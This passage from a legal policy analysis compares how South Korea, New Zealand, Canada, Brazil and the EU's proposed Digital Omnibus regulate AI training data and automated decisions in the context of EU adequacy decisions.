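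The exception does not help a company that the GDPR binds directly. The German subsidiary still needs a legal ground to send the footage. If the parties already intend to train the robot on the footage when it leaves Germany, training is part of the purpose of the transfer, and the subsidiary has to justify the training under EU law.

It is less clear whether this makes Korean protection inadequate. In the EU, the carmaker could decide for itself, without a regulator checking first, that training was compatible with the original purpose and that its interest outweighed the pedestrians'. Korea would be stricter in requiring prior approval, a published decision and manifestly low risk, but more lenient on informing people and on sensitive data. A Commission official could defend the robot project as equivalent in substance, but would find it harder to defend an approval that let a company train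 on European patients' records without their consent.

The PIPC can avoid the problem more easily than its Japanese counterpart because it decides each case individually. It could make the exclusion of European data a condition of approval, or write a further supplementary rule. Either way, it would have to ask applicants where their data came from. The Commission recommended in July that the PIPC carry out random checks of compliance with the supplementary rules, and these checks would also help show whether European data had ended up in a training set.

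Moving supplementary rules into PIPA has a drawback, because the National Assembly can add exceptions to PIPA at any time. The EU-only rule on sending data to other countries could lapse because PIPA covers the subject, but the Assembly has now let the PIPC set aside Article 28-8, which governs transfers abroad, for foreign contractors. The immediate loss of protection is probably small, since the old rule dealt with sharing data with third parties, and PIPA separately requires a binding contract with every contractor.

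### What the European bodies said about the bill

In its report, the Commission covers the amendments of 2023 and 2025, praises the safeguards against automated decisions and concludes that Korea remains adequate. It asks for random checks and for clearer information about valid transfer tools, including a statement that Cross-Border Privacy Rules certificates are not among them. The detailed findings are in a staff working document, SWD(2026) 231, but the report's conclusions and recommendations do not mention the AI bill. The Commission almost certainly knew about the bill, because a committee had approved it in May and the PIPC, the Commission's main partner in the review, was publicly promoting the exception a week before the report came out.

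The silence is legally defensible, because the Commission has to assess the law in force and a bill can still fail. But in 2025 it waited for the final text of the British bill before renewing the British decisions. The Korean decision, unlike those, has no expiry date, so the Commission could finish its review and leave the bill for later.

The EDPB adopted its *Statement 2/2026 on the first review* (2026) more than eleven weeks after the bill's final vote. The Board's announcement of the statement discusses the right against automated decisions, transfers and the PIPC's stronger enforcement powers, but not the AI exception. Its chair, Anu Talus, welcomed amendments that had "facilitated the processing of data by controllers" while keeping protection essentially equivalent. She was probably referring to the earlier reforms, which the review covered, but Korean officials could still quote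 her if EU officials later objected to the exception.

### The longer interval between reviews

The 2021 decision provided for a review every three years. The Commission now wants to review it every four years because the first review went well. The EDPB has agreed, but the Commission still has to consult the member states' representatives.

In practice this changes less than it seems to. The first report was late even for a four-year cycle. If the Commission counts four years from that report, the next review will be due in mid-2030, when the exception should have been in force for about three years. A three-year cycle would have made it due in 2029. The Commission can also act between reviews.

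The Commission mainly lost an opportunity to raise the exception with Korea. A review obliges Korean officials to answer questions and the Commission to publish a view. By the next one, the PIPC will have built up its own practice on the exception, and the Commission would have to object to projects already under way, after calling Korean protection adequate when the bill was nearly complete. Korea values the status, and the PIPC publicised the result the day after the review, as MLex's *South Korea retains adequacy status under EU's GDPR* (2026) reports. But nobody in Brussels has publicly told Korea that the exception puts that status at risk.

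The Commission has the best chance of influencing the exception before it takes effect, six months after promulgation. The decree has yet to set the rules on safeguards, risk assessments and the shorter procedure, and the PIPC plans to consult experts and companies on them. The Commission could then ask the PIPC to exclude European data, or at least to require a risk assessment whenever an applicant wants to use such data. Neither change would require another vote in the National Assembly.

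## New Zealand, Canada and Brazil: keeping old status and winning new status

New Zealand and Canada have long held adequacy, which the European Commission confirmed in January 2024, although neither country's national privacy law gives people a right against automated decisions. Brazil gained adequacy two years later with a weaker right against automated decisions than the EU's, because its president had vetoed human review in 2019 and the EU never asked Brazil to restore it. Countries seem to have more reason to please the EU before they get a decision than afterwards, but the pressure on Brazil mostly concerned its data regulator's independence and had little to do with AI.

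### The 2024 review of the older decisions

The Commission adopted eleven of its current adequacy decisions under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, including Canada's in 2001 and New Zealand's in 2012. The decisions stayed in force when the GDPR began to apply, and the Commission was supposed to report on them by May 2020. It published its report in January 2024 and found that all eleven countries and territories still provided adequate data protection.

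The Commission mainly recommended that Canada's Parliament write into law some safeguards that had developed below the level of legislation, for example in the privacy commissioner's guidance. It suggested using a reform already before Parliament, but did not make adequacy depend on it.

New Zealand and Canada kept their status even though neither gives people a right against automated decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the EU's 2018 checklist, which says people should be able to learn the reasons for such a decision and contest it if it was based on wrong facts. The Commission usually answers that a company in the EU will normally make the decision itself. That reasoning would also apply to New Zealand and Canada, and the General Court accepted a version of it for the United States in the Latombe case.

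### New Zealand's duty to notify

New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 requires organisations to take reasonable steps to check that personal data is accurate before they use it, and lets people see and correct their data. Someone refused a loan by a lender's software can challenge wrong data in her file but cannot demand that a person look at her case. A separate law on official information requires public bodies, but not private lenders, to give reasons for decisions about people.

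Until 1 May 2026, New Zealand required an organisation to explain what it was doing with personal data only if it collected the data directly from the person. The Privacy Amendment Act 2025 now also requires an organisation that gets the data from someone else to take reasonable steps to tell the person that it has the data, what the data is for, who will receive it, and that the person may see and correct it.

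If a recruitment firm in Auckland buys profiles of engineers from a data broker and ranks the engineers with software, it now has to tell them about the profiles, unless an exception applies. An engineer who finds a mistake in her profile can have it corrected, which may improve her ranking. She has no right to know how the software ranked her or to ask for a human to redo the ranking.

The duty has even less effect on AI training, because organisations need not notify people about publicly available information. A developer that scrapes New Zealand websites can usually rely on this exception.

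The government's main reason for the change was that people cannot exercise their rights over data they don't know an organisation holds. It also wanted to keep New Zealand's law in step with that of its trading partners and to protect its adequacy status. A Labour government introduced the bill in September 2023, while the Commission was still reviewing that status. A coalition led by the National Party passed it two years later, twenty months after the Commission had confirmed the status. This is fairly good evidence that adequacy can influence a country that already has it, though the influence concerned notification, where New Zealand's law had an obvious gap compared with the EU's.

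New Zealand's privacy regulator warned that adequacy is not a "set and forget" matter and that the country has to develop its law to keep the status, according to *Explaining New Zealand's GDPR adequacy decision*, a commentary by the law firm Buddle Findlay. The regulator asked for stronger requirements on automated decisions, new privacy rights and civil penalties for serious breaches, none of which are in the 2025 Act. Some of these changes would give the regulator more powers, so it has a reason to stress the risk to adequacy.

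### Canada's attempt to reform privacy and AI together

Canada's federal law on personal data in business is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, or PIPEDA. It relies heavily on consent and has no general equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis, so on paper it restricts AI training more than the GDPR does. In 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators found that Clearview AI had broken Canadian law by scraping billions of photographs without consent for a face-recognition service. But the federal commissioner can only make recommendations and then go to court, and cannot fine a company that ignores them.

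The government tried to replace this law with Bill C-27, which it introduced in June 2022. The bill had three parts: a new privacy act, a tribunal to hear privacy cases, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

The privacy act would have let people ask for an explanation when an automated system made a prediction, recommendation or decision that could significantly affect them. It covered systems that only advise a human, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not, but it lacked Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions and its right to human review. It would also have given the commissioner power to issue orders and introduced fines of up to 5% of global revenue for the worst offences. Companies could have used data without consent for some legitimate interests, which would have benefited developers.

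The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The original text left the definition of these systems to later regulations. The minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also have supervised it. Many witnesses told the parliamentary committee that the government had consulted too little, and some wanted to separate the act from the privacy reform.

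The government kept them together, and the bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. The Governor General ended the parliamentary session at his request, so the bill lapsed. An earlier privacy bill had also lapsed when Trudeau called an election in 2021.

Domestic politics explains both failures, but combining privacy and AI in Bill C-27 probably made the second more likely. The adequacy test covers only the privacy half of the bill, which the Commission had pointed to as an opportunity. By attaching AI rules to it, Canada delayed the reform that mattered for its adequacy status. The Commission's favourable report in January 2024 may also have made the privacy half less urgent, although evidence of this is hard to find.

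Evan Solomon became Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025. He said that year that the government would not bring back the AI act in its old form, and promised new privacy legislation. Canada kept its adequacy status after the bill failed because the Commission had already found the existing law adequate.

Quebec has its own privacy law, which since September 2023 has required companies to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. On request, a company must also explain the main factors behind the decision and let the person put their case to an employee who can review it. Canada's adequacy decision covers organisations subject to the federal law, so Quebec's rule did not help Canada keep its status.

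### Brazil's veto of human review

Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD) dates from 2018 and closely resembles the GDPR. Its Article 20 originally let people request that a human review decisions made about them by software alone. President Michel Temer removed the reference to a human in December 2018. Congress restored human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it that July. He argued that the requirement would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand.

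People in Brazil can demand a review of an automated decision, but the law does not say whether a person must carry it out. If a bank's software refuses someone a credit card, the bank could arguably meet the requirement by running the application through a second program.

She can also ask for the criteria and procedures behind the refusal. The bank may withhold them as a trade secret, in which case Brazil's data regulator, the ANPD, can audit the system for discrimination. The European Commission concluded in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), which granted Brazil adequacy, that companies therefore cannot use secrecy to refuse such a request. This is too optimistic, because the audit informs the regulator rather than the woman, covers only discrimination, and is optional for the ANPD. In the EU, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment would prevent the bank from withholding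 the explanation entirely.

Brazil's rule covers a broader range of decisions than the EU's. It applies to decisions that affect a person's interests, expressly including those that define a consumer or credit profile, whereas EU law requires a legal or similarly significant effect. A credit agency that produces a score would probably fall under Article 20 directly. The CJEU had to interpret "decision" broadly in SCHUFA to reach a similar result.

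### What the EU said about Article 20

The Commission covered automated decisions in one paragraph. It repeated that a company in the EU will typically make them, and wrote that Brazilian law governs them "in a way similar to Article 22", citing the ban on discriminatory processing, the right to a review and the right to information. It did not mention that Brazilian law does not require a human reviewer, or that Brazil has no general ban on automated decisions.

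The EDPB wrote even less. Its *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision*, adopted on 4 November 2025, says that Article 20 of Brazil's law "in substance mirrors" Article 22 of the GDPR. Less than three weeks earlier, in its opinions on the UK, the EDPB had expressed concern about what people would lose when safeguards replaced a ban, although British law guarantees human intervention and Brazilian law does not. This may be because British law had departed from a text the EU knew well, which made the change easy to see, while the EDPB was comparing Brazil's law with the GDPR for the first time and found the two similar overall.

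This test is easier than the checklist suggests for a country that already has a provision on the subject. Brazil gained adequacy without having to undo the veto, so adequacy did nothing to restore human review there. Brazilian officials may have privately offered to undo it and the Commission may have thought that unnecessary, but there is no evidence of this in the published documents.

The Commission also left automated decisions and AI off the list of matters it will watch particularly closely in Brazil. The list covers impact assessments, limits on transparency, notification of data breaches, penalties and government access to data. The first two items follow requests from the EDPB, which had noted that Brazilian law does not clearly oblige companies to assess high-risk uses of data in advance. For companies that use AI on personal data, impact assessments may be the most important item.

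### Training on public data under Brazilian law

The text of the LGPD is looser than the GDPR on several rules that matter for AI training. It lets anyone reuse publicly accessible personal data for a new purpose if the purpose is legitimate and specific and the person's rights are preserved. The GDPR also requires the new purpose to be compatible with the old one. The EDPB noticed this difference but was satisfied because the ANPD asks for compatibility in its guides on legitimate interests and academic research.

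Brazil's law also lists the support and promotion of a company's own activities as an example of a legitimate interest. The EDPB thought this example broad and again relied on the ANPD's guide, which requires the interest to be lawful, tied to a specific situation and linked to explicit purposes.

The right to object is also weaker under the LGPD. A person can oppose processing that does not rest on consent only if the company is breaking the law. Under the GDPR, a person can object to a lawful use based on legitimate interests, and the company then has to justify continuing. The European Commission found an equivalent, which it called an "indirect right to object", in another LGPD article, under which processing ends when the person communicates with the company, subject to the public interest. That reading may be correct, but much depends on it, because objecting is often the only practical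 way for people to keep their posts out of a training set.

Brazil's equivalence with EU law on reuse and legitimate interests depends partly on guidance from the ANPD, its data protection regulator, which can revise that guidance without a vote in Congress. The Commission distinguishes the guidance from the ANPD's binding regulations. If the ANPD rewrote it to favour AI developers, some of the reasons for Brazil's adequacy would be gone even though the statute had not changed.

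### The order against Meta

The ANPD has so far been willing to act against a large AI developer. In June 2024, Meta changed its privacy policy to let it train generative AI on Brazilian users' public posts. On 2 July, the ANPD ordered it to stop, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about 7,800 euros) for each day it did not comply. The order was an emergency suspension while the regulator investigated, although Fortune's *Meta banned from mining data to train its AI models in Brazil* (2024) described it as a ban.

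The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, a detailed account of the case, sets out the regulator's reasons:

- Photographs, videos and posts can reveal someone's politics, religion or sexuality, and Brazilian law does not allow companies to use such sensitive data on the ground of legitimate interests.
- People had posted to keep in touch with friends and family, often long before the policy changed, and could not have expected Meta to use the posts for AI training.
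- Meta had not told Brazilian users about the change directly, and they needed eight steps to reach the form for opting out.
- Meta had not shown how the training served the best interests of children, as Brazilian law requires.

The ANPD pointed out that Meta had treated Europeans better, informing them by email and in its apps. EU law therefore served as a benchmark in the Brazilian case, because the ANPD could ask why Brazilians did not get the notices Meta had already built for Europeans. The ANPD could have done this even if Brazil had never applied for adequacy.

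Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, but the regulator upheld the order on 10 July because Meta had not given dates for the improvements it promised. On 30 August the ANPD accepted a more detailed plan and lifted the suspension, except for data about people under 18. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days in advance, to simplify the opt-out form and open it to people without an account, and to pseudonymise data before training. The ANPD did not decide whether legitimate interests can justify AI training at all.

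British and Irish regulators had asked Meta to wait, while Brazil's issued a binding order, but all three eventually let the company train AI on adults' public posts if people could opt out. Brazil's regulator did so first, two weeks before Meta announced that it would resume in Britain and nine months before it began in the EU.

The European Commission later cited the order as evidence of the ANPD's "strong record of enforcement", without mentioning that the regulator had lifted most of the suspension after eight weeks. The order was better evidence than the ANPD's fines, because Meta could not ignore an order to stop but would hardly notice a fine of the size the law allows. The law caps fines at 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue or 50 million reais, about 7.8 million euros, per violation. The regulator's first fines, against a telecommunications company, came to 14,400 reais in total.

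The reasons that the Future of Privacy Forum reports for the ANPD's intervention all come from Brazilian law, and Facebook alone had 102 million active users in Brazil, which was reason enough to act. These reasons explain the decision without assuming that the ANPD wanted to impress Brussels. Whatever the regulator's motive, the case shows that strict enforcement on AI can help a country's application.

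### What Brazil changed before the decision

The strongest signs of EU influence concern the ANPD. Brazil made the agency more independent in stages while seeking recognition, and both the European Commission and the EDPB credited Brazil for this. Each step also has another possible explanation.

| Date | Change | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | The constitution recognises a right to data protection | A 2020 Supreme Court ruling had already treated it as a fundamental right |
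| 2022 | The ANPD gains autonomy over its decisions and finances | The law that created the ANPD had provided for a change of status |
| August 2024 | The ANPD issues binding rules on sending data abroad | Brazilian companies needed rules for their own transfers |
| September 2025 | The ANPD becomes a full regulatory agency with 200 new posts and longer terms for directors | A new law gave it responsibility for protecting children online |

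The Brazilian government upgraded the ANPD on 17 September 2025, 12 days after the Commission published its draft decision and while the EDPB was preparing its opinion. But the law on protecting children online has the same date as the upgrade, and the regulator could hardly have taken on that task with its existing staff of about 140. The government had to act because of that law, though adequacy may have affected the form or timing of the upgrade.

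The Commission also had its own reasons to reach a positive conclusion, which reduces the pressure on an applicant. Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* describes the decision as part of a wider trade partnership between the EU and several Latin American countries. According to MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions*, the arrangement should bring stability to international operations such as cloud computing, which benefits companies on both sides.

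### Brazil's AI bill and the rules that came first

Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill (No. 2338 of 2023) in December 2024. Like the EU AI Act, it sorts systems by risk. People affected by a high-risk system would have the right to an explanation, to contest a decision and to have a human review it, taking account of the context, the risk and the state of the technology. These rights would restore part of what Bolsonaro vetoed. The bill would also have the ANPD coordinate AI regulation. The Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it when the Commission granted adequacy.

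The Commission did not wait for the AI bill, since adequacy does not require an AI law. Brazil's adequacy status therefore puts little pressure on the Chamber to keep the right to human review in the bill. If the Chamber passed the bill without that right, people in Brazil would be no worse protected than they were when the Commission made its decision.

The ANPD has filled some of the gap with guidance. Furtado's *What Brazil's ANPD expects from companies using generative AI* describes a document from late 2024 that explains how data protection law applies to the training and use of generative models. The document is not binding, though Furtado, a lawyer, advises companies not to overlook it. The regulator has also asked the public about AI and automated decisions. *Nota Técnica 12* (2026), the ANPD's analysis of the replies, lists 18 lawyers among 54 individual respondents, and 23 people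 who gave no profession, so the replies are a poor guide to public opinion. The consultation could still lead to rules on how companies must carry out reviews under Article 20. Those rules might let the ANPD bring back human review in some form, though companies would argue that Congress deliberately left it out.

New binding rules on AI in Brazil have come from two 2026 presidential decrees on online harm. One imposes duties on AI applications, among others, to protect women, including from the spread of intimate images without consent. The ANPD has begun to monitor whether providers are ready to comply. The other decree contains specific obligations that affect children's use of generative AI, a subject that the Brazilian government put on its draft regulatory agenda. Neither subject is a condition of adequacy, and Brazil has regulated AI fastest in areas where there was domestic political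 demand for it.

### Is the pressure greater before a decision?

The Commission probably has more influence over countries applying for adequacy status than over those that already have it. An applicant gets nothing until the Commission is satisfied, and the Commission can let talks continue without publishing a refusal. Once a country has the status, the Commission has to act to take it away, which would disrupt European companies. South Korea's AI exception, passed four weeks after a favourable review, fits this pattern.

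The record on AI rules only partly supports this. The table compares what the laws in this section offer a person when a private company's software refuses them credit.

| Law | Can she get an explanation? | Can she have a human review the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | No specific right | No |
| Canada, federal | No specific right | No |
| Quebec | Yes, on request | She can put her case to an employee able to review it |
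| Brazil | Yes, limited by trade secrecy | She can demand a review, but not necessarily by a human |

Brazil, the newest of the three to gain adequacy status, has a better rule on automated decisions than New Zealand or Canada. But its Congress adopted that rule in 2018, years before the Commission's draft decision, and Brazil weakened it in 2019 without harming its later bid for adequacy. Quebec provides the strongest right, but has no adequacy decision of its own. Nothing in these cases suggests that the EU used its power over an applicant to obtain a better rule on automated decisions.

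Pressure from the adequacy process had more effect on institutions. Brazil strengthened its regulator before it received adequacy status. New Zealand's government introduced its notification bill while the Commission was reviewing the country, although Parliament passed it only after the review ended. New Zealand's adequacy decision was already eleven years old when the bill appeared, so the pressure may depend more on whether the Commission is about to judge a country than on whether the country already has a decision. Canada is a counterexample, since its Parliament has been slow to act on a recommendation from the same review.

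Kenya is the next country seeking an adequacy decision and has held talks with the European Commission since 2024. In the joint statement of November 2026, the Commission said that mutual recognition would help digital trade, research cooperation and investment.

Kenya has little left to change in its rules on automated decisions. Its Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions like those in Article 22 of the GDPR. Even where an exception applies, the person can ask the company to reconsider or to make a new decision that does not rely on software alone. Kenya's parliament copied this model from Europe five years before the adequacy talks began. Brazil's experience suggests that any changes the Commission requests will concern the regulator's independence and resources, or the state's access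 to data.

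## The EU loosens its own rules: the Digital Omnibus

The adequacy test compares a country's law with the EU's, so when the EU loosens its law, other countries have less to match. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their version, which would state in the GDPR that companies may use personal data to develop AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. If that version became law, Japan's rules on training data would still be looser than the EU's. South Korea's would be looser mainly for sensitive data, and Britain's would not be looser at all.

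### What the Commission proposed

According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the part of the package that postponed deadlines in the EU AI Act has been in force since July 2026. The part on data is still a proposal.

The Digital Omnibus's main GDPR change for AI was a new Article 88c. It would have let a company rely on legitimate interests when it needs personal data to develop or operate an AI system, unless people's rights outweigh its interest or another law requires consent. Companies already use this ground, so the change would mostly have confirmed existing practice. *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025), by the law firm William Fry, lists an "unconditional" right to object and a documented three-step test among the safeguards the Commission added. The right to object would have been stricter than the current GDPR, which lets a company override an objection if it shows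 compelling reasons to continue.

A related exception would have covered sensitive data that developers collect by accident, provided they tried to avoid collecting it and removed what they found. This would have solved a problem that the CJEU created for web scrapers in 2023, when it held that the ban on using sensitive data can cover a whole batch that mixes sensitive and other data.

The Commission also rewrote Article 22 to list the cases in which a company may take a significant decision by automated means alone. It kept the three existing cases (contract, legislation and explicit consent) but added that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. A small bank whose staff could easily read every loan application could then have let software refuse applicants, which it would struggle to justify today. For contracts, the rule would have been close to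 Britain's new one, but a company scoring people with whom it has no contract would still have needed their consent or a law allowing it.

The third change concerned the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted to add that information is not personal data for a company that cannot itself identify the person, even if somebody else can. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the list that links the two, and gives the coded records to an AI developer. If the developer cannot realistically identify the patients, it could train on the records without following the GDPR, though the hospital would still have to follow it. The Commission presented the change as a summary of a CJEU judgment from September 2025, in which the court accepted that such coded data is not always personal data for the recipient.

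### How the member states changed it

The governments at first rejected most of this. In February 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired the Council of the EU, circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The campaign network EDRi welcomed this draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text seemed to remove the new definition of personal data and the changes to Article 22. In a second draft in April, the Council opposed Article 88c outright, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

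Within weeks, MLex found, a draft of 21 May again contained wording that let AI developers rely on legitimate interests. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a June commentary from Truth on the Market, suggests that this wording was in the recitals, the explanatory passages of an EU law, which are not binding in the way its articles are. By September Ireland had taken over the chair, and a leaked Irish draft again contained a full article on AI. The campaign group noyb pointed out that most American and Chinese AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Ireland's position may have helped the clause, but it had begun to return while Cyprus still held the chair.

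The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but succeeded two weeks later, after Ireland had strengthened the protection of trade secrets. The agreed text is the 179-page Council document 14756/26, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany objected to the text's handling of trade secrets and cookies and to the lack of an impact assessment. It had supported looser rules for AI, so its vote is not evidence that it opposed the AI clause.

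The table compares the current law with the two proposals.

| Subject | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests as a ground for AI | Allowed case by case | Named in Article 88c | Named in Article 88bis |
| Right to object | The company may continue for compelling reasons | Unconditional | The existing right |
| Sensitive data left in training sets | No specific exception | Exception with safeguards | Exception with safeguards |
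| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower | Same wording, with a new article on coded data |
| Automated decisions | Ban with exceptions | Wider contract exception | Probably unchanged |

According to Cornelißen, Article 88bis of the Council's text would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, though they would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. This would extend the right to object, which today does not cover, for example, processing based on a contract.

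The exception covers only sensitive data left in a training set incidentally. A developer that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A company could therefore keep a model trained on web pages that mentioned a few people's illnesses, but could not use the exception to collect medical records on purpose.

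The governments kept the wording of the definition of personal data, but a new Article 25a brings back part of the Commission's idea. Coded data would not be personal data for a third party who cannot identify the people behind it, but the GDPR would apply again if that party passed the data to somebody who can. A contractor that handles data for a client would always be under the GDPR. This explains why White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the definition as unchanged, while Rijo describes a new one that depends on who holds the data.

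The governments have probably left Article 22 unchanged, since they dropped the Commission's version in their first draft and White mentions no change to the article. The mandate would also make it easier for companies to refuse excessive requests for access to data. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU derived the right to an explanation of automated decisions from the right of access, so a broad reading of "excessive" could weaken the right to an explanation too.

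### What remains before it becomes law

The Council's text is only its negotiating position. Talks can start once the European Parliament adopts its own, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Ireland's Council presidency ends in December, so Lithuania will probably lead the talks for the Council.

Two parliamentary committees, one for industry and one for civil liberties, share responsibility for the proposal (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Their joint draft report from June largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP, the Parliament's largest group, as weakening privacy.

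After the talks, Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text. The GDPR is therefore unlikely to change before the second half of 2027, and the AI clause could still change or disappear.

### Clarification or free pass?

The Commission and the governments say they are simplifying the rules without lowering protection. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, said the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", White reports. Helen McEntee, the foreign minister, promised to keep high standards for privacy, according to The Brussels Times.

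The think tank CERRE argues in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that the AI clause is one of the package's real gains because legal uncertainty has held back AI development in Europe. This argument has some merit, since the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models left a lot to case-by-case judgement, whereas a clause in the GDPR itself would bind every authority and court in the EU.

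The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides for privacy professionals, they saw no need for the clause adding legitimate interests as a ground for training AI. If legislators kept the clause, the authorities wanted it to be clear about how interests are weighed and about the right to object, and to require more transparency.

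In July the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) described what existing law already allows. A private developer can scrape personal data on the ground of legitimate interests if it passes the three-step test. It should filter out certain kinds of data and skip websites that clearly oppose scraping. It might not have to inform people individually if that would take disproportionate effort. A developer that follows this advice would gain little from Article 88bis except certainty.

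The authorities objected much more strongly to the new definition of personal data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The governments largely sided with the authorities on this point, though Article 25a is a partial retreat.

Latvia raised a different objection in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) published in March. It argued that the GDPR applies in the same way to every technology and that an exception for AI alone would undermine that. For example, a shop could cite Article 88bis if it analysed its customers' purchases with a machine-learning model, but not if it did the same analysis in a spreadsheet.

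The harshest critic, noyb, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the law would presume that an AI company's interest outweighs people's rights, so companies could use everything they have collected over decades, including data about people who were never their customers. It also says the references to the right to object and to safeguards add nothing, because both already apply. It predicts that large American companies would gain most, since few European firms have as much data or money.

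noyb's central claim is probably too strong. Article 88bis refers to the legitimate interests ground in Article 6 of the GDPR, which requires weighing the developer's interests against those of the people whose data it uses. As Cornelißen describes the clause, a developer that skipped this weighing would still break the law. The clause also leaves in place the separate ban on incompatible reuse, so a company with twenty-year-old chat messages would still have to show that training on them is compatible with the reason it collected them. noyb implies that the right to object applies today under every legal ground, which is incorrect.

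The group is right about other things. The clause covers operating AI as well as developing it, and companies now use AI in most of what they do. The Council also seems to have dropped the unconditional right to object, which was the Commission's most useful concession. A court that reads a clause on AI next to the general rule may well conclude that legislators wanted the weighing to favour developers, even if the text does not say so.

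### Britain, Japan and South Korea compared with the Council's text

If the Council's text became law, the four sets of rules on training would compare as follows. The Japanese and Korean exceptions are not yet in force.

| Question | EU, Council text | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who weighs the developer's interest against people's? | The developer | The developer | Nobody in the individual case | The regulator, for data reused under the exception |
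| May a company deliberately train on health data without consent? | Generally no | Generally no | Yes, for statistical processing | Yes, with the regulator's approval |
| What if a scraper collects sensitive data by accident? | It must delete it or keep it out of answers | No settled rule | It may use it if it was already public | No special rule |
| Can a person object? | Yes | Yes | Not under the exemption | Yes, but the company can probably refuse |

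Under the Omnibus, Britain's rules on training data would no longer be looser than the EU's. British developers use the same legal ground and three-step test but have no exception for leftover sensitive data, so the EU would be looser on that point. Britain would need a new Act of Parliament to copy the exception, because the 2025 Act does not let ministers use regulations to change the conditions for using existing kinds of sensitive data. Britain would still be looser on automated decisions if the EU leaves Article 22 as it is.

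Japan's rules would still be clearly looser, because Article 88bis would not allow anything like sharing named medical records without consent. The Council's text therefore narrows the gap with Japan for ordinary personal data but hardly changes it for medical records.

For ordinary data, South Korea's exception would be stricter than the EU's rule because it requires prior approval. For health data, it would be looser because the regulator can approve training on records that a European company would have to delete. The Commission could defend the Korean carmaker that trains a robot on street footage more easily than before, but not a Korean company that trained on European patients' files.

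The Commission would judge other countries' laws against the new EU law at the next adequacy reviews, in 2029 for Britain and probably 2030 for South Korea. Countries would not have to weaken their own rules to match the EU's, since adequacy sets only a minimum level of protection.

Article 25a could affect adequacy more directly than the AI clause. Suppose the hospital in Lyon sends coded records to the company in Osaka and keeps the key. If the company cannot identify the patients, the records would not be personal data for the company. The hospital could then argue that it had not transferred personal data abroad, and so needed neither an adequacy decision nor a contract. There is also a strong argument that it had, because the records are still personal data for the hospital. The Council wants the EDPB to explain how companies should code and anonymise data, and that guidance may determine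 how much data leaves the EU outside the adequacy system.

### The Charter as a minimum

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights limits how far Parliament and the Council can loosen the GDPR, because the Charter has the same legal force as the EU treaties and so ranks above the GDPR. Article 8 gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. Anyone who uses the data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and either with the person's consent or on "some other legitimate basis laid down by law". People have a right to see and correct their data, and an independent authority must enforce these rules. Any limit on the right to data protection must be set by law, preserve the right's essence, and be necessary and proportionate.

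The CJEU enforces this against the EU's own legislators. In 2006 they passed a directive requiring phone and internet companies to store records of everybody's communications for at least six months. In 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court annulled the whole directive because it interfered with private life and data protection more than was strictly necessary.

One person could start a legal challenge to Article 88bis. Suppose a woman in Vienna finds that a company has trained a model on her old posts in a forum about depression. She objects, the company refuses, and the Austrian regulator sides with the company because of Article 88bis. She goes to court and argues that the article violates the Charter. If the judges doubt that the article is valid, they have to ask the CJEU, since only it can declare an EU law invalid.

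The CJEU might not need to annul the article. In its 2022 judgment on airline passenger records, it upheld the EU law but interpreted it so strictly that much of the practice had to change. It could do the same here by requiring that developers actually weigh each kind of use and that people's interests can prevail. Annulment would be a serious possibility if the final text contained the automatic priority that noyb describes and allowed no other result. In comments published by the Council of the EU, even Germany, which wanted to exempt small businesses and low-risk uses of data from the GDPR, asked for this only as far as allowed by EU primary law, which includes the Charter.

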